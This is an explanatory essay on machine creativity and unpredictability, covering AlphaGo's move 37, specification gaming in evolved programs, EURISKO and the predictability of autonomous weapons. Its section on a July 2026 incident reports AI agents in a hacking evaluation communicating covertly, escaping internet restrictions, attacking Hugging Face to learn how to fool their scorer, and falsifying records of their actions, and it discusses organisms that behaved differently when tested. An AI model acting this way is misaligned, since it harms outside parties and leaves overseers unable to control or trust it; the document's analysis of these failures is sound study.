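Riedl leaves out aesthetic value, and the result need be no better than an unskilled person could manage. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) therefore interprets success as compelling evidence of intelligence. It is less clear that success is evidence of creativity. A dull story with aliens and a talking cat would pass, and Boden would also want to know how the system arrived at it, as she did with Gelernter's proof. In 2014 Riedl said that no story generator could pass. Current language models can write the talking-cat story easily, which shows that they can follow complicated instructions,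 but people can do that without being especially creative. *Creativity and Machine Learning* adds the practical objection that the test takes a great deal of human work.

### Move 37

The best-known case of a machine surprising experts comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Players had long thought this kind of move gives the opponent too much territory when played that far from the edge. Commentators wondered whether it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move.

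AlphaGo chose its moves with the help of two neural networks and a search. DeepMind had trained the policy network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, so that it could estimate how likely each move was. The value network, which had learned from games that AlphaGo played against itself, estimated who would win from a given position. The search tried out sequences of moves, and at each step it favoured the move with the highest total of

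Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result of the move so far, P is its probability according to the policy network, N is the number of times the search has tried any move from that position, n is the number of times it has tried this move, and c is a constant. The second part of the formula is a bonus for moves that look promising or that the search has rarely tried.

An example with invented numbers shows how the search can come to try a very unlikely move. Let c be 5 and N be 10,000. A natural-looking move with P = 0.3 that the search has already tried 5,000 times gets a bonus of about 0.03. A move with P = 0.0001 that it has never tried gets 0.05. If the two moves' average results are equal, the search now tries the unlikely one. If the results are good, Q rises and the search returns to that move more often. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most.

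David Silver, who led the research, reported that AlphaGo had put the probability of a human playing move 37 at about one in 10,000. For someone expecting a human move, the move therefore had a surprisal of about 13.3 bits. But AlphaGo itself ranked the move first by the end of its search, so an observer with a copy of the program and enough computing power might have expected it.

Such figures let DeepMind's researchers explain the move up to a point. The policy network gave it a low probability, but the search found that it led to positions the value network rated highly. The researchers were much less able to explain why the value network rated those positions highly. Whether AlphaGo passes the Lovelace Test again depends on how much an explanation has to include.

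Bringsjord does not think it passes. When his interviewer at Mind Matters raised the move, he replied that Go is "absolutely not a difficult game" if we ignore limits on time and energy. An algorithm for perfect play exists, since in principle one could work through every possible game. By contrast, nobody has an algorithm for writing a novel that makes readers feel what a character feels.

Bringsjord's condition about how hard the task is does not appear in the original test, and it excludes too much. A simple algorithm could in principle find any proof in Lean by listing all possible proofs in order of length and checking each one. By Bringsjord's reasoning, then, neither a machine nor a mathematician originates anything by proving an open conjecture. But the existence of a hopelessly slow method is little evidence of how someone actually reached a result. Bringsjord's contrast with novels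 does reflect a difference, though, since Go and Lean both have an exact test of success and fiction does not.

The same page links to an article by Brendan Dixon, who argues that AlphaGo showed no more creative insight in its winning move than in its ordinary ones. The same procedure did choose all of them. But Hills and Bird said much the same of Herschel's good and bad ideas, and they counted all of them as creative.

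In Boden's terms, move 37 was exploratory. The rules of Go allowed it, and AlphaGo did not change its networks or search method during the game. The move also meets the complexity requirement Bundy suggested, because it came from a little-explored part of a vast space.

Someone could still call the move transformational if they took the conceptual space to be the accepted style of professional play, which included a rule of thumb about the fifth line. Ritchie would point out that it is too easy to choose that description after seeing how much people admired the move. The rule of thumb was also never strict, and the policy network had learned it as a low probability, one in 10,000, rather than as a prohibition. Wiggins's framework better describes what happened to the human players. Their rules stayed the same, but they had learned that their search technique had been missing good moves.

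### Predicting moves and predicting winners

An observer who could not have guessed move 37 might still have expected AlphaGo to win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, discussed this combination in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008). His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If you could foresee every move of a stronger chess player, you could play just as well by making those moves yourself.
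2. You can't play as well, so there must be moves that you can't foresee.
3. But you know that the player is trying to win, and you have reason to think the player is good enough to do so.
4. You can therefore predict that the player will win without knowing how.

In a companion essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived somewhere else and took different turns.

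A reader's comment under *Expected Creative Surprises* uses a formula to show that you can, without contradiction, expect a certain amount of surprise even when you don't know which move is coming. Suppose you correctly give three possible moves probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The likeliest move has a surprisal of 1 bit and each of the others has 2 bits, so you expect an average of 1.5 bits, which is what you will get over many such positions.

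Unpredictable moves are not enough to win. Suppose a player in a simplified game has to make 40 moves, and each time you can narrow the choice to two that look equally good to you. One keeps the player in the game and the other loses at once. A strong player can tell which is which and survives all 40 moves. A player who tosses a coin each time is just as hard for you to predict, at 1 bit per move, but has only about one chance in 1.1 trillion of surviving. You can therefore predict that the strong player will survive and the other will almost certainly lose, even though you can't predict either player's moves.

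*Vingean uncertainty*, an article named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, applies the argument to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew it would try to win. The article concludes that as programs become more intelligent, we become less confident about their exact actions and more confident about the outcome.

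That last part depends entirely on the third step, which requires knowing the player's goal and its strength relative to the opposition. Before the match in Seoul, Lee and many other professionals expected him to beat AlphaGo easily. They knew the program's goal but misjudged its strength. Even somebody who had judged it correctly would have wrongly expected AlphaGo to win the fourth game, which Lee won after a brilliant move.

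AlphaGo's goal was at least certain, because the rules of Go define winning and DeepMind had trained AlphaGo to win. When a system is trained to be generally helpful, we have to infer its goal from its behaviour. Saying that it has a certain goal already involves predicting what it will do in situations where nobody has observed it. The goal therefore can't replace such predictions, because our confidence in the goal depends on them.

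### Whether a weaker agent can predict a stronger one

In 2019, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued more generally that nobody can accurately predict all the decisions of a system more intelligent than they are. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could predict every decision of a superintelligent system, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligent system is by definition more intelligent than any person, so no person can predict all its decisions.

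An extract in Mind Matters (2019) supports this with examples. The developers of Deep Blue, of the chess and Go program AlphaZero, and of Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, did not know what their systems would do at each turn. The extract also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system.

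The proof depends on the step from predicting decisions to being equally intelligent, and Watson is a good counterexample. The host of a quiz show has the correct answers on cards, so he can predict what Watson will say whenever it is going to be right, and he could give the same answers himself. This does not make him as good at the quiz as Watson, because he is using information that Watson lacks.

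In a question on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a reader raises another difficulty. Someone could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by running all its computations by hand on paper. In practice this would take too long. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person working through one a second would need more than 1,100 years to predict a move that took it three minutes. But a second computer could do the work in time, and the person reading its screen would not need to understand chess. A weaker agent can therefore predict a stronger one by using a copy with a head start and the same input.

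Yampolskiy could reply that the person and the copy together are as intelligent as the original system, and the proof holds if we count them together. But it then applies only to people who have to rely on their own abilities, and engineers seldom do. The proof also rules out only predicting *all* of a system's decisions. When Deep Blue was in check and had one legal move, a beginner could predict that move with certainty.

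The rule of thumb about surprise is even less reliable. A perfect noughts and crosses player will never surprise an adult who knows the game, however intelligent it is in other ways. A coin toss surprises everyone and involves no intelligence. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* also allows that an AI could be less capable than people overall and still use strategies we can't predict, because it searches possibilities that people find hard to think about. Being unable to predict a machine is therefore weak evidence that it is more intelligent than we are.

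We can predict much about a system even when we can't predict its decisions, partly from what it is able to do. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't reach out and tip the board over. Knowing what a system can do gives no such assurance about an AI agent that can send emails and run programs, because its possible actions are much harder to list.

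Other predictions rely on checking the results. Adamczewski and Bloom could not foresee how Astra would approach the Erdős conjectures or which it would settle, but they could be confident that any proof Lean accepted would be valid. They did not need to know anything about Astra's goals or intelligence.

Knowing an agent's goal lets us predict only the outcomes that the goal includes. Yudkowsky can be confident of reaching the airport because his friend wants to get him there and knows the way. He can't predict from this whether his friend will break the speed limit, and if the flight leaves soon, a driver who cares only about getting him there in time has a reason to speed.

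## Unforeseen behaviour in evolved programs and AI agents

Much like the airport passenger, engineers who let a program search for a design can state what they want from the result, but the design it finds may do badly on anything they leave out.

### Why a search finds what nobody had in mind

Evolutionary algorithms, which imitate natural selection, provide many clear examples. They work as follows:

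1. The designer chooses a way to write candidates down, such as a string of ones and zeros, which determines what candidates are possible.
2. The designer writes a fitness function, which gives each candidate a score.
3. The computer generates random candidates and scores them.
4. It copies the best ones with small random changes, scores the copies, and repeats.

The designer usually expects a certain kind of solution, but the algorithm uses only the score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it. Researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tested whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed the test because it contained no numbers out of order.

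Such a test can miss many wrong outputs. Suppose a program should sort the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and can output any list of up to three of these numbers, with repeats allowed. There are 40 possible lists, including the empty one. Twenty of them pass a test that only checks that no number comes before a smaller one, but only the list 1, 2, 3 is correct.

This is specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a stated objective in a way its author did not intend. Some surprising results are not gaming. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, to see whether they would arrive at a well-known method that relies on slight turns to left and right. Many of the robots instead spun towards the light in loops. The search was more likely to find spinning because far more settings produce it than the delicate steering. Spinning also worked better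 at high speeds, and the robots got stuck in corners less often.

Training a neural network with rewards differs in detail from evolving programs, but the designer again provides a score and a range of possible behaviours, and the training finds whatever scores well.

Surprising behaviour was unpredicted, meaning that nobody foresaw it, but it was unpredictable only for observers who could not have foreseen it. GenProg's trick seems to have been merely unpredicted, because anyone who had asked which lists contain nothing out of order could have thought of the empty list.

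Lehman and colleagues explain such surprises partly by citing Turing's 1936 work on what no general method can predict, but a person could have thought of the empty list without running GenProg. Their warning about hindsight bias is more relevant. People overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened, and it is much easier to ask the right question about a test after seeing a program exploit it.

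### A circuit that used its chip

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes an experiment at the University of Sussex, where Boden also worked. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit directly on a chip whose cells software can reconfigure. He used 100 cells, whose functions and connections took 1,800 bits to describe, so there were 2^1800 (about 10^542) possible circuits.

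The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. This would have been easy with a clock, but Thompson did not provide one. A signal passes through a cell in a few billionths of a second, and the tones' cycles were about 100,000 times longer than that. Many people thought the task was impossible.

The fitness function was essentially |k₁A − k₂B|, where A and B are the average outputs for the two tones and k₁ and k₂ are constants. When both constants were 1, quirks in the measurements gave points to useless circuits that passed the input to the output, and the search got stuck on them. Thompson chose new constants that gave these circuits a score of zero.

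Each generation had 50 circuits, and testing one took five seconds. The search ran for 5,000 generations over two to three weeks and tested at most 250,000 different circuits. None of the first 50 could do the task at all. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on the screen, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values and checked whether the circuit still worked. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse. Thompson suggests that they affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Lehman and colleagues add that the circuit worked only at the lab's temperatures and relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that chip.

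The circuit was new, surprising and useful, so it meets Boden's three conditions if an evolutionary search can count as the system that has the idea. The search through strings of 1,800 bits was exploratory, since the encoding allowed the winning string from the start. The result looks transformational as electronics, because digital designers treat each cell as a logic gate that outputs 0 or 1, and this circuit did not use its cells that way. But the search had never followed the designers' rule and so could not drop it, which means that the transformation, if there was one, was in the designers' idea of what such a chip could do.

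Thompson had foreseen the result in general terms. He tested the circuits on a real chip rather than in a simulation so that evolution could make free use of the chip's physical behaviour. But according to Lehman and colleagues, he had not expected unconnected cells to matter.

No one could have predicted that detail from the design alone. The circuit's behaviour also depended on physical properties that Thompson's 1,800 bits did not describe, so an observer would have needed the chip itself, at the right temperature, to work out what the circuit would do.

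### A radio in place of an oscillator

In 2002, Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* described an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regularly repeating signal. According to Boden, the team was amazed to get a primitive radio receiver, which picked up and modified a signal from a nearby computer monitor. This too was specification gaming, because the output did oscillate and the scoring evidently did not check whether the circuit had generated the oscillation itself.

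Boden uses the radio to answer critics who say that no program can produce a real transformation. These critics accept that a program can improve a sense its designers gave it, but argue that it cannot acquire a new one, because the designers decide in advance what kinds of data it can receive. On this view, an artificial eye could not evolve if the designers had never thought of light. Boden replies that this may be true of pure simulations, but that the circuit interacted physically with the room and acquired a sensor for radio waves that nobody had planned.

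All printed circuit boards have some of the properties of an aerial, and the evolutionary search used them. Similarly, Bird and Layzell point out that the small bones in the mammalian ear evolved from jaw bones, which had earlier been gill arches in fish.

The team had not considered those properties beforehand, though they could have. Boden says other factors were "not merely unforeseen but unforeseeable". They included how close the monitor was, the order in which the team had set the switches, and a soldering iron that happened to be plugged in on a nearby workbench.

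This is close to the distinction between unpredictable and unpredicted, but whether something is foreseeable also depends on how specific the prediction has to be. The researchers could see the soldering iron but had no way of knowing that it would matter when countless other things in the room did not. Yet they could have predicted that the circuit might respond to *something* in its surroundings, especially after Thompson's experiment at the same university six years earlier.

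Because so much depended on accidents, Boden doubts that researchers could confidently set out to evolve a new sensor. She concludes that machines can sometimes produce genuine transformations unexpectedly, but is less sure that they can do so except by accident. The researchers also had to recognise that the circuit was a radio, because the search could only give it a high score.

### How many of the surprises were gaming

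Lehman and colleagues collected first-hand stories like these from researchers who work with digital evolution. From 90 submissions they selected what they count as 32 anecdotes, which they present under 27 headings:

| Kind of surprise | Headings | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The score rewarded something the researchers did not want | 5 | Simulated creatures bred for speed grew tall and fell over |
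| The search exposed or exploited a fault | 6 | A simulated aircraft brake produced forces so large that the computer recorded them as zero |
| A legitimate solution exceeded expectations | 8 | A six-legged robot walked on its elbows |
| The result resembled something in biology | 8 | Self-copying programs became parasites that used their neighbours' code |

By this count, 5 of the 27 headings (19%) are about specification gaming in the narrow sense. Adding every heading about faults brings the total to 11 (41%), but not all of those stories involve gaming. In one, a fault had disabled a robot arm's main motor, and the arm still reached its target by whipping its elbow round. These figures do not measure how often gaming happens in practice, because the organisers picked the best stories. The organisers believe the most common source of surprise is probably a mismatch between what researchers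 reward and what they want.

The elbow-walking robot's gait seems to have been merely unpredicted. The researchers had looked for the fastest way to walk for every combination of times that its six feet could spend on the ground, including zero for all six. They thought walking without using the feet was impossible, but the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. They could have thought of this by asking which other parts of the robot could touch the floor.

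Other stories suggest that it is hard to foresee every loophole even when researchers are looking for them. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some became tall towers that did not move. To prevent this, he scored them instead by how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures then became long poles that kicked their foot into the air as they fell over head first.

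Charles Ofria's experiment is more worrying, because the digital organisms in it behaved differently when they were tested. He wanted to stop them from evolving to reproduce faster. Whenever one mutated, his system measured its reproduction rate in a separate test environment and removed the organism if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates eventually rose anyway, because the inputs in the test environment were always the same and the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received them.

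Ofria then made the test inputs as varied as the normal ones, but the organisms began to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their reproduction. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then reproduce faster outside it. He finally solved the problem by tracking each family line and removing any organism that would have reproduced faster than its ancestors.

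The test removed the organisms that reproduced quickly while Ofria was measuring them and left those that did so only at other times, so none of them had to intend to deceive anyone. The same could happen to any developer who keeps the systems that behave well in tests.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability by requiring each agent to use a particular software weakness to obtain a hidden string of data, called a flag.

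METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems, and that no human directed these actions.

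The first explanation, reported by Fortune (2026) in late July, was that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags. But they had read a description of ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI puts more emphasis on attempts to look up solutions online, which it calls a primary driver of the incident.

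METR inferred these motives from about 1,300 transcripts that included the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse them, and they describe these analysing agents as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated were also at least partly inaccurate about what an agent had done, because agents had been testing ways to mislead the scorer.

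Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that an agent's individual steps can be creative even if the final product is not, as when a chef invents a new way to cut carrots for an ordinary stew. OpenAI says the agents found previously unknown security flaws and combined them. Those steps were new and they worked, so they count as creative if value means being good of its kind, as Gaut suggests for torture devices. In Boden's terms, they seem combinational and exploratory rather than transformational, since human hackers also look for unknown flaws and combine them.

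The agents were trying to game a specification that they had misunderstood. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have submitted their flags and stopped. According to OpenAI, none of their further work improved their scores, so the final result was worthless even by the agents' own standard.

This makes it harder to predict behaviour from goals. Someone who knew that the agents were pursuing a high score, and how the scorer worked, would have expected them to submit the flags. To predict the attack, that person would have needed to know what the agents mistakenly believed about the scorer. OpenAI's correct knowledge of the scorer would have been misleading.

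### What OpenAI could have foreseen

OpenAI had anticipated some of the danger. It ran the agents in isolated virtual computers, restricted their internet access, and monitored many of its training runs for misbehaviour. But those monitors did not cover this evaluation. The agents also ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, because the company wanted to measure what the agents could do.

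An OpenAI team had noticed agents leaving messages and gaining forbidden internet access in late May. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or how significant the communication was. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

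The test itself was another reason for concern, because its 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved before the incident. Tasks from this group made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. With this information and the signs from May, someone at OpenAI could have predicted by early July that agents stuck on impossible tasks would try to cheat and would share what they learned. Described in those general terms, the behaviour was unpredicted rather than unpredictable.

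OpenAI also found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. This is weaker evidence that the company could have foreseen the attack, because OpenAI measured these trends afterwards, with monitors it had improved using lessons from the incident.

The particulars were much harder to predict, including the choice of Hugging Face as a target, the number of agents that joined in, and the mistaken belief that kept them working. The agents also influenced one another. One doubted that the attack was authorised, but carried on after another agent told it to go ahead. Others read the same message board and refused to take part. An observer would have needed to know which messages each agent would read, and how it would respond, to predict which agents would join.

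As with the logistic map, rates are easier to predict than individual events. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. But OpenAI could measure this rate only after it knew what behaviour to look for.

### A familiar type with unfamiliar details

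One view is that researchers had long expected such failures. OpenAI classifies much of the behaviour as reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward in an unintended way. It cites an example from a decade earlier, when an agent playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Lehman and colleagues had connected their stories to AI safety in 2018 and advised designers to look for ways an agent could exploit seemingly harmless choices.

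The other view is that nobody could have listed the details in advance. OpenAI says future incidents may not resemble this one, and it wants methods that work against "new and unforeseen forms of misalignment". Krcah's experiment with jumping creatures supports this view, because he did not foresee the second loophole even after seeing the first.

Both views are right, because they describe the behaviour at different levels. Foreseeing the type of behaviour is often enough to guard against it. A team that wants an ordinary oscillator can shield the circuit from outside signals without knowing that a soldering iron will matter. A company can cut its agents off from the internet without guessing which website they might attack.

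OpenAI tried to restrict the agents' internet access, but they got round the restrictions. A barrier can have flaws that a search may find. During the development of the video game NERO, players put walls round evolving robots to teach them to go round obstacles. The robots instead evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game's software and let them walk up the walls. Designers therefore have to predict how their safeguards might fail as well as how the system might misbehave.

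How suddenly new behaviour appears also matters, because developers can measure a gradual trend and prepare for it, while earlier tests may show no sign of behaviour that appears all at once. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to ask whether an agent's misbehaviour emerged suddenly or unexpectedly, and whether particular training runs reinforced it.

OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training and requiring monitoring for all training and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools. When a monitor raises an alert of the highest severity, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Like Ofria's eventual fix, this relies on catching bad behaviour as it happens rather than predicting it. It also relies on accurate records of what the agents are doing, and some of the agents in July had been trying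 to falsify those records.

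## Unpredictability in autonomous weapons

OpenAI did not want the surprises its agents produced in July 2026, but an army may want a machine that surprises the enemy. Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO surprised its opponents in a war game in 1981, and again under different rules in 1982.

### EURISKO's fleets

Lenat wrote EURISKO to change its own heuristics, which his earlier program AM could not do. Lenat (1983) reports in *EURISKO* that he first tried to find new heuristics the way AM had found new mathematical concepts, by making small edits to Lisp code. This almost always produced useless rules. He then split each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots, such as the conditions for using it and the actions it recommended. Most small changes to a slot produced another meaningful rule.

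EURISKO treated heuristics as concepts, so heuristics could work on other heuristics or on themselves. Boden gives the example of a heuristic that checks how useful a rule has been. If EURISKO has used a rule several times without an interesting result, it will use that rule less often. If the rule has helped occasionally, EURISKO may make more specialised versions of it. The heuristic for specialising rules is also useful only some of the time, so EURISKO can specialise that one too. Boden therefore credits the program with transforming its own style of processing as well as its concepts. But when Lenat let EURISKO edit the code that controlled its overall operation, the result was always bugs.

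In the game Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of up to 100 spaceships. A ship has about 50 parameters, such as armour and agility, with roughly ten values each, so there are about 10^50 possible ships and even more possible fleets. Lenat typed 146 concepts from the game into EURISKO, which then designed fleets, simulated battles between them, and derived new design rules from the differences between winners and losers.

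Most players in the 1981 tournament brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had concluded from their own computer model that this was the best possible fleet. EURISKO started from a similar fleet but ended with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In the first exchange of fire, it typically lost about 15 ships (16% of its fleet) and sank about five (25% of the enemy's). After four exchanges, the enemy had one ship left and EURISKO had 46. EURISKO won the tournament, although Lenat had never played the game.

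The organisers changed the rules for 1982, which made many of EURISKO's designs illegal or useless. Its more general heuristics still worked, including one for choosing nearly extreme solutions. This time most of its ships were very fast and had no armour, and it won again. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, quotes Lenat as saying that the organisers then asked him to stay away, and threatened to end the tournaments if he won in 1983.

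Much of EURISKO's success came from loopholes the game's designers had not foreseen. For example, when enemy fire hit a ship's crew, the rules reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat admits that little of this would help a real navy, so the designs were valuable only by the standards of the tournament.

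Lenat also says that he deserves about 60% of the credit for the victory and EURISKO 40%. After every 12 hours or so of running, he read the results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He says the program came up with all the innovative designs, but that neither of them could have won alone. A commenter in *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a LessWrong discussion, suspects that even 40% is too generous to the program, because Lenat was trying to promote it. This is a guess, but Lenat is the only source for the figure.

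EURISKO sometimes surprised Lenat as well. Johnson reports that during one run, Lenat noticed that a new heuristic's value score kept rising, though all it did was find the concepts with the highest scores and enter its own name as their creator.

This did little harm, because Lenat checked the program's work before using it. Before the tournament, EURISKO had simulated about 10,000 battles, and he knew what his fleet could do while his opponents did not. A commander likewise wants a weapon that the enemy can't predict but their own side can, which is consistent because unpredictability depends on the observer.

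An autonomous weapon system makes this harder. Once someone activates it, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so it makes some of its choices after the commander's last chance to check them. Lenat also had the complete rules of the game, which no army has for a war.

### Technical and operational predictability

Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examines what it means to call a military AI system predictable or understandable. Put simply, a system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if it does so "for intelligible reasons".

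People can explain events they could not have predicted, and they can also predict how a system will behave without understanding it. Soldiers may know from long experience that a sensor fails in fog without knowing why.

Holland Michel also separates technical from operational predictability. Roughly, a system is technically predictable if it performs its task as well as people have come to expect, and operationally predictable if they can foresee what it will do on a particular mission. His example, quoted at length in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood 2024), is a drone that maps a network of tunnels on its own. The drone may be exceptionally reliable, but the people who send it in don't know what it will encounter, so they can't know exactly what it will do. Holland Michel concludes that every autonomous system is operationally unpredictable to some degree, even when it works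 perfectly.

Suppose the drone always takes the wider passage at a fork, and passes ten forks before it turns back. Someone with a map of the tunnels can predict its whole route. Without the map, they can't tell which of 2^10 = 1,024 routes it will take, but they can still predict that it will stay in the tunnels and return with a map of its route. Operational unpredictability is therefore harmless if it affects only the route. If the drone is armed, the people who send it in also need to know whom it might attack.

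Nathan Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, accepts that nobody can foresee the drone's exact actions, but he does not find this troubling. We also can't foresee exactly what a soldier sent into the tunnels will do, or what a deterministic program will do if we don't know its inputs in advance. He thinks we should ask whether we can predict what a system will do *given* various inputs.

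This usefully separates ignorance about the machine from ignorance about the world, but a commander has to deal with both. In war, some of the inputs come from an enemy who is trying to make the machine fail. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) lists decoys, jamming, hacking and the use of civilians as shields among the possible causes of failure. An enemy who finds an input the weapon's testers never tried has good reason to use it again.

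### More accurate but less predictable

In 2016, the American ethicist Wendell Wallach discussed how learning affects predictability in an address to the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, Wallach (2016) says that a weapon is predictable if, within the limits of the task it was designed for, it behaves as its designers anticipate and produces the result they intend.

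The last part of this definition goes too far because it confuses predicting what a weapon will do with being satisfied with what it does. A missile that always lands 200 metres short does not produce the intended result, but anyone who knows about the fault can predict where it will land.

Wallach's main claim is that machine learning can make a system more accurate at particular tasks while making its overall behaviour less predictable. He gives no numbers, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose testers show a weapon's recognition program 1,000 vehicles, 100 of them under trees. It misidentifies 50, all of them under trees. After further training it misidentifies only 10, but nobody can find a pattern in those errors.

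The program's accuracy has risen from 95% to 99%, but the old version was safer for a commander who knew about the trees, because its errors were predictable. The commander could have used it only in the open, where it made no mistakes in 900 attempts. If the new version's errors are evenly spread, it would make about nine mistakes in the same 900 attempts, and the commander would have no way of avoiding them.

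Wallach also says that only exhaustive testing can establish whether a complex system will behave in an uncertain manner, and that such testing may be impossible. Ruling out every failure does require exhaustive testing, but testers can estimate how often a weapon fails without trying every case. If a weapon completes 300 independent trials without attacking a wrong target, they can be fairly confident that it attacks wrong targets less than 1% of the time, because a weapon with a 1% error rate would pass all 300 trials only about 5% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials.

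Such figures apply only where conditions resemble those of the test. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications (2025)* gives the example of a targeting model that learns to recognise vehicles in forests but misidentifies them in a desert. More trials in the forest would not have revealed this problem. *UNIDIR's AI in the Military Domain (2025)* also names poor, scarce or biased data as a source of unpredictable outcomes, including violations of international law.

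The figures also hold only if the weapon stays the same. Wallach's objection is much stronger for systems that keep learning after deployment, because anything they learn can change the program that passed the test. He calls deploying systems that can alter their own programming "foolhardy" and says that constantly retesting them is impossible. EURISKO also altered its own heuristics, but it did so in Lenat's office, where he could discard the results.

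### What designers can foresee in law

Continued learning also causes a legal problem. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that develop or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. If the weapon keeps learning after lawyers approve it, its program may be different by the time an army uses it. Wood cites McFarland and Assaad (2023), who argue that learning in the field calls for a much stricter review but does not automatically make a weapon illegal.

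Responsibility often depends on foresight as well. It is hard to blame designers for harm that nobody in their position could have foreseen, and the designers of a learning system may be unable to foresee what it will learn after its release. This seems to leave a gap in which a weapon can kill civilians without anyone being at fault.

The gap is smaller than it looks, because the designers may be able to foresee the type of harm, if not the details, as OpenAI could have done with its agents. They know that a weapon that revises its criteria for targets may revise them badly, even if they don't know that it will come to classify school buses as troop carriers. Their decision to release the weapon despite this risk can be blameworthy.

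UNIDIR argued in 2016 that holding someone responsible would not be enough to prevent accidents. Autonomous weapons are likely to be complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a failure in one part immediately affects others. Such systems have failed in ways that neither designers nor operators anticipated, even where accountability was strict and engineers had added backups. UNIDIR's examples include the Chernobyl reactor and the two space shuttles that NASA lost with their crews. Punishing someone may encourage others to take care, but it doesn't help them foresee an interaction that nobody knew about.

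### Who needs an explanation

One possible remedy for the unpredictability of opaque weapons is "explainable AI", a set of methods for making an AI system's decisions intelligible to people. Both the United States Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) have named explainability as a factor in the responsible use of military AI. Explainability also interests lawyers. The first of ten questions in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) is whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. In the law of armed conflict, to discriminate means to distinguish lawful targets from protected people and things.

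Wood argues that explainability matters mostly to designers and that soldiers need predictability instead. Many autonomous weapons already in use contain no AI. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar signals, and some ship and base defences fire at incoming objects according to their speed and heading. A soldier who knows when such a weapon works and when it doesn't can use it responsibly without being able to explain what happens inside it.

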